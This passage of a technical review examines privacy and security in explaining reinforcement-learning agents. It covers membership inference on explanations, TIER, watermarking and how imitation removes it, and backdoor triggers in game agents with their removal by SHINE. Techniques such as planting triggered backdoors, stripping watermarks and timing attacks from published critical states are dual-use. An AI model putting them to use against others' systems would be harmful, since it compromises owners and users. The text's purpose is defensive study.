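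With a large dataset, the loss of fidelity was small. On nearly nine million film reviews, with ε = 0.1 per explanation, the private method and LIME agreed on an average of 3.9 of the five most influential words. On about 12,000 pictures of faces, the explanations looked meaningful only when ε was above 0.07.

The evidence that this protects privacy is the mathematical proof, since the experiments measured accuracy and use of the privacy budget without testing an attack. The proof mainly covers the explanation dataset. If the classifier memorised its training data, explanations based on its answers can still reveal that data. For an ordinary classifier, the guarantee for training records weakens in proportion to m, the number of records in the dataset, so it would be meaningless for a million records.

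For a Pong agent, the explanation dataset would be a collection of states from recorded games. Consecutive states are very similar, so the method could presumably reuse explanations often. But it might then give the same explanation just before and just after the agent switches actions, when a developer most needs to see the difference.

### Training the model privately

The owner can protect the training records themselves by training the model with differential privacy. The usual method limits how much each record can contribute to an update of the network's weights, then adds noise to the update. Anything later computed from the network without going back to the training records has the same privacy guarantee, so the owner can publish any number of saliency maps computed this way without weakening that guarantee.

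Huang and colleagues tested this on vision transformers, large image networks already trained on a general collection of pictures. They fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without differential privacy, and ran their attack on the explanations. Without a defence, the attack identified 9.3% of training-set members on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.4% for a standard attack that uses the model's loss.

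With private fine-tuning at ε = 0.5 or 1, the attack did no better than guessing. It had slight success on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, and at ε = 2 for two of the explanation methods. Huang and colleagues report that the networks remained accurate. The result at ε = 8 is encouraging because the formal guarantee is weak there, but the result applies only to the attacks they ran. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, not the images used to pretrain the networks.

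Private training can reduce accuracy much more without this head start. Patel and colleagues trained private networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy fell from 83.6% without privacy to 81% at ε = 10, 74% at ε = 2 and 52% at ε = 0.5, which is barely better than chance. At ε = 0.5, explanations of a private face classifier also marked randomly scattered pixels as important. These explanations may have faithfully reflected a network that had learned almost nothing.

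Huang and colleagues did not measure whether private training made their explanations less useful. Nobody in these studies attacked the explanations of a privately trained agent either.

### TIER

TIER is a defence against Liu and colleagues' attack on image classifiers. The T stands for "trajectory", which Sharma and colleagues use to mean how a classifier's confidence falls as the attacker removes more of an image's important pixels, not an agent's states, actions and rewards.

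During training, TIER finds the most important pixels using the network's own gradients, covers the top 5%, 10% and 20% of them, and discourages large or uneven changes in the prediction. The aim is to make the network react to training images as it does to any others. The network minimises

L = L_CE + λ(L_KL + β L_var)

L_CE is the ordinary classification error. L_KL measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the pixels are covered, and L_var measures how much the fall in confidence varies between images. The settings λ and β control the strength of the defence.

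This table compares networks with no defence, with TIER, and with differential privacy at ε = 100. The attack figures are balanced accuracies for the version that uses SmoothGrad:

| Images | Test accuracy: none | TIER | Private | Attack: none | TIER | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 42% | 14% | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 77% | 40% | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| CINIC-10 | 63% | 62% | 32% | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
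| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 75% | 74% | 26% | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| OpenForensics (real and fake faces) | 70% | 67% | 26% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

TIER made the attack much weaker and usually cut accuracy by only a few points. The comparison with differential privacy is less convincing. OpenForensics has only two classes, so the private networks' 26% accuracy is probably worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with how they were trained. Huang and colleagues' results show that private training can work much better when the network is first trained on other data.

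TIER may also have changed the signal the attack relies on without removing it. Before the defence, covering 10% of the pixels in CIFAR-100 images changed the predictions more for members than for non-members. Afterwards, it changed them less for members, and statistical tests separated the two groups even more clearly. An attacker who knew about TIER could train shadow models with it and learn the reversed pattern. When Sharma and colleagues trained an attack directly on the protected CIFAR-100 network's members and non-members, it still achieved an AUC of 0.69.

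The defence also made explanations less faithful. The correlation between a pixel's importance score and its effect on the prediction fell from an already low level, mostly between 0 and 0.1, to around zero. Many maps still resembled the originals by one similarity measure, so users might not notice that they had become less accurate.

Nobody has tested TIER on an agent, and it could be a bad fit for Pong. Covering the top 5% of the agent's input would remove about 1,400 pixel values, probably including the ball and the paddle. Training the agent to act much the same without those values would teach it to ignore what it needs to see.

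### What private reinforcement learning protects

Differential privacy for an agent depends on what counts as one record. A record could be a single step, a whole trajectory, or everything that one user contributed. The same value of ε can give very different levels of protection under these definitions.

Suppose a hospital trains a treatment policy with ε = 0.1 for each step. If a patient's trajectory has 50 steps, the guarantee for the whole trajectory is ε = 50 × 0.1 = 5. Including that trajectory in the training data could then change the probability of a given published output by a factor of up to about 148. If the patient has had four such hospital stays, the guarantee for all of them together is ε = 20, which is no protection in practice.

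The steps in a trajectory are closely related. For example, a patient's diagnosis may influence all 50 steps, so hiding whether one step was in the data does little good if the other 49 reveal the same diagnosis.

A hospital would usually want to protect each patient's data as a whole rather than individual steps. It could limit each patient's total contribution to an update and add enough noise to hide that contribution. This usually reduces accuracy more than protecting steps does, especially when there are few patients.

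When an agent learns while serving people, its recommendations to each person have to depend on that person's own data. A treatment recommended to a patient, for example, reveals something about the patient's condition to anyone who sees it. Joint differential privacy therefore limits what one person's data can reveal through the actions recommended to everyone else. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier work achieved this for agents that serve a different person in each episode.

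Private training doesn't cover a list of influential training trajectories. The list uses the training data again, so it needs its own budget.

### Private policies and the reward function

Protecting training data doesn't necessarily protect the reward function. In a recommendation system, the rewards may be a customer's ratings. Prakash and colleagues tested whether an attacker could work out the rewards from policies trained with differential privacy. Their definition of privacy treats two reward functions as neighbours if they differ by no more than a set amount, so it is meant to protect the rewards themselves.

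One study trained agents on 24 versions of FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal. Half of the grids were 5 by 5 and half were 10 by 10. The agents were trained with eight private methods, based on value iteration, DQN and PPO, at eight privacy levels from ε = 0.1 to ε = 10, as well as without privacy. The attacker knew the policy and how the environment responds to actions, and used inverse reinforcement learning to look for a simple reward function that would make the policy clearly better than the alternatives.

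The reconstructed rewards were about equally far from the real ones at every privacy level. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the private policies failed to protect the reward function. In some examples from value iteration, the reconstruction showed walls and rewarding paths from the original.

But the error would also stay the same if the attack recovered little from any policy, private or not. For DQN and PPO, the standard deviation of the training noise ranged from 0 without privacy to 94,229 at ε = 0.1, on a scale where each contribution was at most 1. An agent trained with that much noise should have learned almost nothing about the rewards. If its policy led to reconstructions as good as those from an agent trained without noise, the attack probably recovered little from either.

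A useful control would be an attacker who guesses the rewards from the environment alone. Comparing the two attackers would show how much the policy revealed. The experiment also didn't include published explanations. An attacker with the agent's action values could calculate the rewards more directly, so this would be a harder test of a private policy.

A policy that earns a high return has to reflect the rewards to some extent, so no defence can hide them completely. If an agent reliably walks to one corner of a grid, an observer can guess that something valuable is there, even if the owner added noise during training.

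### Legal duties to explain

The law sometimes prevents an owner from withholding an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

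The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which is also one of the most useful kinds of explanation for copying a classifier.

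A company can't refuse a customer access to information simply by claiming that it is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

The ruling leaves room for some of the defences. The right belongs to the person affected, so a company doesn't have to publish the explanation for everyone. A short, coarse explanation may even be easier to understand. However, an explanation so noisy that it misdescribes the decision would probably not meet the Court's standard. Blocking a customer just because their case was close to the boundary would also be legally risky.

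Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a similar right when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make decisions that significantly affect them. These systems include ones that assess creditworthiness or choose job applicants. The person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the data protection right, this right can apply when a human makes the final decision.

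This right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has since moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the systems that Article 86 covers. The right is in a separate chapter from the main duties, so lawyers could argue that it already applies, but in practice people may have to wait until December 2027 to rely on it.

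Neither law would require an explanation of how an agent plays Pong. Both could apply to a policy that sets people's credit limits, whether or not its developer used reinforcement learning. Article 86 often wouldn't cover a hospital's treatment policy, because such a policy would often fall under the rules for medical devices, but the data protection right could still apply if the policy made the decision without a doctor.

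## Protecting an agent whose explanations are known

An owner who has to explain a policy, or who has already published explanations of it, must assume that attackers have those explanations. The owner can still protect the policy by marking it so that copies are recognisable, making its behaviour harder to imitate, or using the explanations to find and fix its weaknesses before an attacker exploits them.

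### Watermarking a policy

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, hide a watermark in a Cart-Pole agent by also training it on a second, secret game. The secret game uses states that never occur in Cart-Pole, with the cart and the pole just outside the ranges the real game allows. It works as follows:

1. The owner arranges four such states in a loop. In each one, the correct push leads to the next state and earns a point. The wrong push costs a point and ends the game.
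2. During training, the agent plays one round of the secret game after every ten games of Cart-Pole.
3. To check a suspicious agent, the owner runs it in the secret game. If it keeps going round the loop, it is probably a copy.

The marked agent scored the maximum of 500 in both Cart-Pole and the secret game. Three unmarked agents also scored 500 in Cart-Pole, but only 1.4 to 2.8 in the secret game. The mark slowed training but didn't make the agent worse at balancing the pole.

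A loop this short would be weak evidence in a dispute. Four states with two actions each allow only 16 sets of responses, so an agent that picked a fixed response to each state at random would pass one time in 16. The risk of a false match may be lower, because the loop requires the agent to push away from the side the pole leans towards, while balancing the pole requires pushing towards that side. A loop of 20 states would reduce the chance of a random match to about one in a million, but would take longer to train.

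The owner also has to feed these impossible states to the suspect's network. Someone who runs a stolen agent as a service could reject them.

A watermark can't prevent copying, because the copy plays just as well as the original. Behzadan and Hsu designed theirs to catch a thief who takes the network itself. They think this kind of theft is often impractical to prevent once the thief has the device the network runs on. A retrained network may follow the loop less reliably, so they suggest using its average score in the secret game to judge how strongly to suspect theft. They didn't test how much retraining the watermark survives.

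### Why imitation removes the mark

Chen and colleagues put this kind of watermark into Cart-Pole agents trained with A2C, PPO and DQN, three for each algorithm, and then copied the agents by imitation. The copies balanced the pole as well as the originals but lost the watermark. The attacker didn't need to know about the watermark to remove it, because the copies learned from ordinary games, where the secret states never come up.

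A published decision tree would presumably lose the watermark in the same way, because VIPER fits its tree to states from the agent's own games. An owner who watermarked the network and then published such a tree would be giving away an unmarked copy.

A watermark survives imitation only if it affects how the agent behaves in ordinary play, which may lower the agent's return. The owner can instead identify the agent by something distinctive that it already does. *FLARE* (2023) fingerprints agents using universal adversarial masks. Each mask is a fixed alteration that changes an agent's actions in many states, and the owner checks whether a suspect agent reacts to it as the original does.

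Imitated copies might share some of these reactions, since some of the altered states that Behzadan and Hsu designed on their copies also fooled the originals. But this partial overlap is far from reliable proof of ownership. A fingerprint that identifies a stolen network file may not identify an imitated copy, so an owner who wants to use one against imitation should test it on imitated copies.

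### Randomising the agent's choices

In their work on imitation attacks, Behzadan and Hsu propose a defence called constrained randomisation. The agent picks at random among the actions that are almost as good as the best one. In state s, it may take action a′ if

Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a′) ≤ Ω

where a\* is the action with the highest value and Ω is the largest loss the owner will accept. (The published algorithm has the inequality the wrong way round, which would let in the costly actions and exclude the cheap ones.) For example, suppose a Pong agent values its three moves at 0.50, 0.48 and 0.10, and Ω is 0.05. It would choose randomly between the first two and never take the third.

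The limit applies to each step, so the losses can add up. If the action values are exact and the discount factor is 0.99, losing 0.05 at every step would reduce the discounted return by 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. To limit the total loss to 0.5, the owner would have to set Ω to 0.005, which would leave the agent fewer actions to choose from. Behzadan and Hsu ran no experiment, so the actual loss and the effect on an attacker are unknown.

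A more basic weakness of the idea is that it randomises the choices that matter least. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, usually only one move is good enough, so the agent always makes it and an attacker can copy it. The copied agent could earn nearly the same return as the original even if the two often chose different actions in other states. The randomness might even help an attacker time an attack, since the states in which the agent never varies its action are likely to be the critical ones.

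Chen and colleagues also suggest making agents' actions more random, but did not test this. They closely copied a PPO agent that already chose its actions partly at random, which suggests that more randomness may not help much.

They also suggest detecting queries from an attacker imitating the agent, or keeping a new training algorithm secret. But their attacker watches ordinary games, so there may be no unusual queries to detect. A secret algorithm would make the agent harder to copy closely with their method. It might not stop reconnaissance, since Behzadan and Hsu used one imitation method to prepare attacks on agents trained with three different algorithms.

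### Hiding an opponent at critical moments

Explanations can also help an owner defend an agent. Guo and colleagues tried using them to defend the runner in the game You-Shall-Not-Pass against a blocker trained to exploit the runner's weaknesses. The blocker falls to the ground on purpose, and seeing this makes the runner fall too.

In games that the runner lost, EDGE gave the most weight to the steps in which the blocker behaved like this. It gave less weight to similar behaviour in games that the runner won. This suggested that the runner would do better if it didn't see what the blocker was doing, so the researchers hid the blocker from it at the critical steps of the lost games.

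The runner's win rate rose by 35.3 percentage points. When other explainers chose the steps, it rose by 8.5 to 25.4 points. The main results don't include a runner that loses sight of the blocker at random steps or for the whole game, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanation. They also don't include tests of the partly blinded runner against an ordinary blocker, which it presumably needs to see.

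The main results also don't include a blocker that has retrained against this defence. Such a blocker might learn to fall at other moments, or to tackle the runner while the runner can't see it. The blocker's owner could work out exactly when the runner can't see it from a published list of the critical steps. A runner's owner who uses this defence therefore has a strong reason to keep the explanation private.

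### Finding and removing backdoors

A backdoor is a harmful response that someone trains into an agent and can later trigger. It closely resembles a watermark, and Behzadan and Hsu warn that an attacker could use their watermarking method to make a self-driving policy behave dangerously after a particular sequence of states.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, use explanations to find the trigger and train the agent to ignore it. Suppose a company buys a Pong agent that plays well until a patch of three by three pixels appears in a corner of the screen. SHINE works as follows:

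1. Record the agent's games, including some that it lost because of the trigger.
2. Use a version of EDGE to find the critical steps in the lost games.
3. Learn a mask that hides as much of the screen as possible at those steps without changing the agent's actions. Whatever stays visible is probably the trigger.
4. Retrain the agent in the environment where the trigger appears, but limit how much its action probabilities can change in states without the trigger.

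This table shows how agents performed while an attacker was using the trigger. In the three robot games, the trigger is an opponent that stands still for a few steps. STRIP is a method for detecting triggers in classifiers, and the researchers could apply it only to the Atari games here. (The Pong scores are evidently averages on a smaller scale than the usual 21 points.)

| Game | Before | Ordinary retraining | Retraining with STRIP | SHINE |
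|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, score | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Breakout, score | 16.4 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 28.6 |
| Space Invaders, score | 108 | 639 | 682 | 833 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, wins | 17.9% | 27.8% | – | 48.2% |
| Sumo-Humans, wins | 10.4% | 23.6% | – | 32.4% |
| Run-to-Go-Ants, wins | 16.2% | 37.6% | – | 52.4% |

Ordinary retraining is a useful control because it uses no explanation. In the robot games, SHINE raised the win rate by 9 to 20 percentage points more than ordinary retraining did. In Pong, however, STRIP achieved most of the improvement without explaining the agent. When no trigger was present, agents repaired with SHINE performed about as well as before or better, whereas ordinary retraining cut the Pong agent's score from 0.68 to 0.29.

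Yuan and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about SHINE. SHINE looks for a trigger in a fixed position, so the attacker could move the trigger around the screen. The researchers tried to build such a backdoor in Pong, but it lowered the agent's average score by only 30% in one version and 1% in another. The attack was therefore too weak to test the defence properly.

An attacker who trains the agent so that its explanations point away from the trigger may be a more serious threat. The researchers left this to future work.

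SHINE can help only after the trigger has appeared and done some damage, although 20 lost games were enough to identify it. *BIRD*, by Xuan Chen, Guo and colleagues, proposes a way to find and remove backdoors in a clean environment, without knowing how the attack works. A buyer could use this method to check an agent before using it. The method might also help a thief remove a watermark, which is also a hidden response to unusual states, but this is only an inference from that similarity.

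If the owner published SHINE's explanation before repairing the agent, anyone could copy the trigger from it and set off the backdoor.

### Practising from critical states

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, use explanations to improve an agent whose training has stalled. RICE makes the agent practise the moments that matter most:

1. Run the existing policy and use a simplified version of StateMask to find the most critical state in the game.
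2. Start some training games from such states and the rest from the normal beginning.
3. Continue training with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the agent tries something new instead of repeating its old habits.

Starting some training episodes from the usual initial states prevents the agent from overfitting to a few situations. On a driving task, an earlier method that started episodes only from critical states lowered the agent's score from 10.3 to 7.6.

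The researchers also ran RICE with randomly chosen states in place of critical ones. In every row of this table, a higher score is better:

| Task | Before | RICE with random states | RICE with critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Defending a computer network | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Altering malware to evade a detector | 42.2 | 48.6 | 57.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |

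The explanation made a clear difference in driving. In Hopper, it added only 15 points to the score, less than the standard deviation of either result. The 9-point difference in the malware task is also uncertain, because it is only slightly larger than the standard deviations. The malware task also illustrates that explanations help whoever holds the policy, who may be an attacker.

These scores measure how well the agents do their tasks, not how well they resist attack. A stronger agent may make fewer mistakes for an opponent to exploit. But in Pong, the moment when the ball reaches the paddle is critical however well the agent plays, so an attacker who can force a wrong move then will still win the point.

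Retraining the agent might make an explanation of its old policy less useful to an attacker, because an explanation of one policy can be misleading about another. But it wouldn't stop an attacker who can train their own agents and use them to learn when to attack.

### Do explanations help defenders more than attackers?

One argument for explaining agents is that explanations help defenders more than attackers, because the owner can retrain the agent to remove a weakness permanently, while an attacker can exploit it only until then. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues agree that transparency can be a powerful tool for securing agents, but they warn owners to consider the risks of making explanations public, especially in safety-critical or competitive settings.

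The experiments don't show that defenders have the advantage. Guo and colleagues used EDGE to both attack and repair agents. To repair an agent, they replayed its lost games up to ten times each, with random actions at five critical steps in a row, and saved any actions that turned a loss into a win. The agent then used a saved action whenever it reached almost the same state again.

| Game | Change in win rate after attack | Change in win rate after repair |
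|---|---|---|
| Pong | −65.5 | +2.8 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.1 | +2.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −43.5 | +1.2 |

The comparison exaggerates the attacker's advantage. An agent that already wins most of its games has little room to improve, and interfering at random steps would have done much of the same damage. SHINE's larger gains suggest that defenders benefit more when there is a single fault to find and remove. But SHINE was tested on planted backdoors, while the repairs had to correct whatever mistakes the agents made.

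Even if defenders do gain more, they don't need to publish explanations to benefit from them. In the tests of blinding, SHINE and RICE, the researchers computed the explanations themselves and used them to change the agent. A developer can do the same before release. A buyer who doesn't trust the developer can run EDGE on recordings of the agent they bought. The benefit to defenders is therefore a good reason to produce explanations, but isn't enough to justify publishing them.

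Publication improves security only if outsiders find weaknesses that the owner missed or didn't want to fix. This could matter a great deal when the owner is careless or has something to hide. But an outsider who finds a weakness may exploit it instead of reporting it. An independent auditor could find some of the same weaknesses without publication, though one auditor will probably miss some that many outsiders would notice.

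Owners who want to publish should first use the explanations privately to find and fix the policy's faults, then publish explanations of the repaired policy. The new explanations would no longer reveal those faults, but they could still show an attacker when a wrong action would do the most harm.
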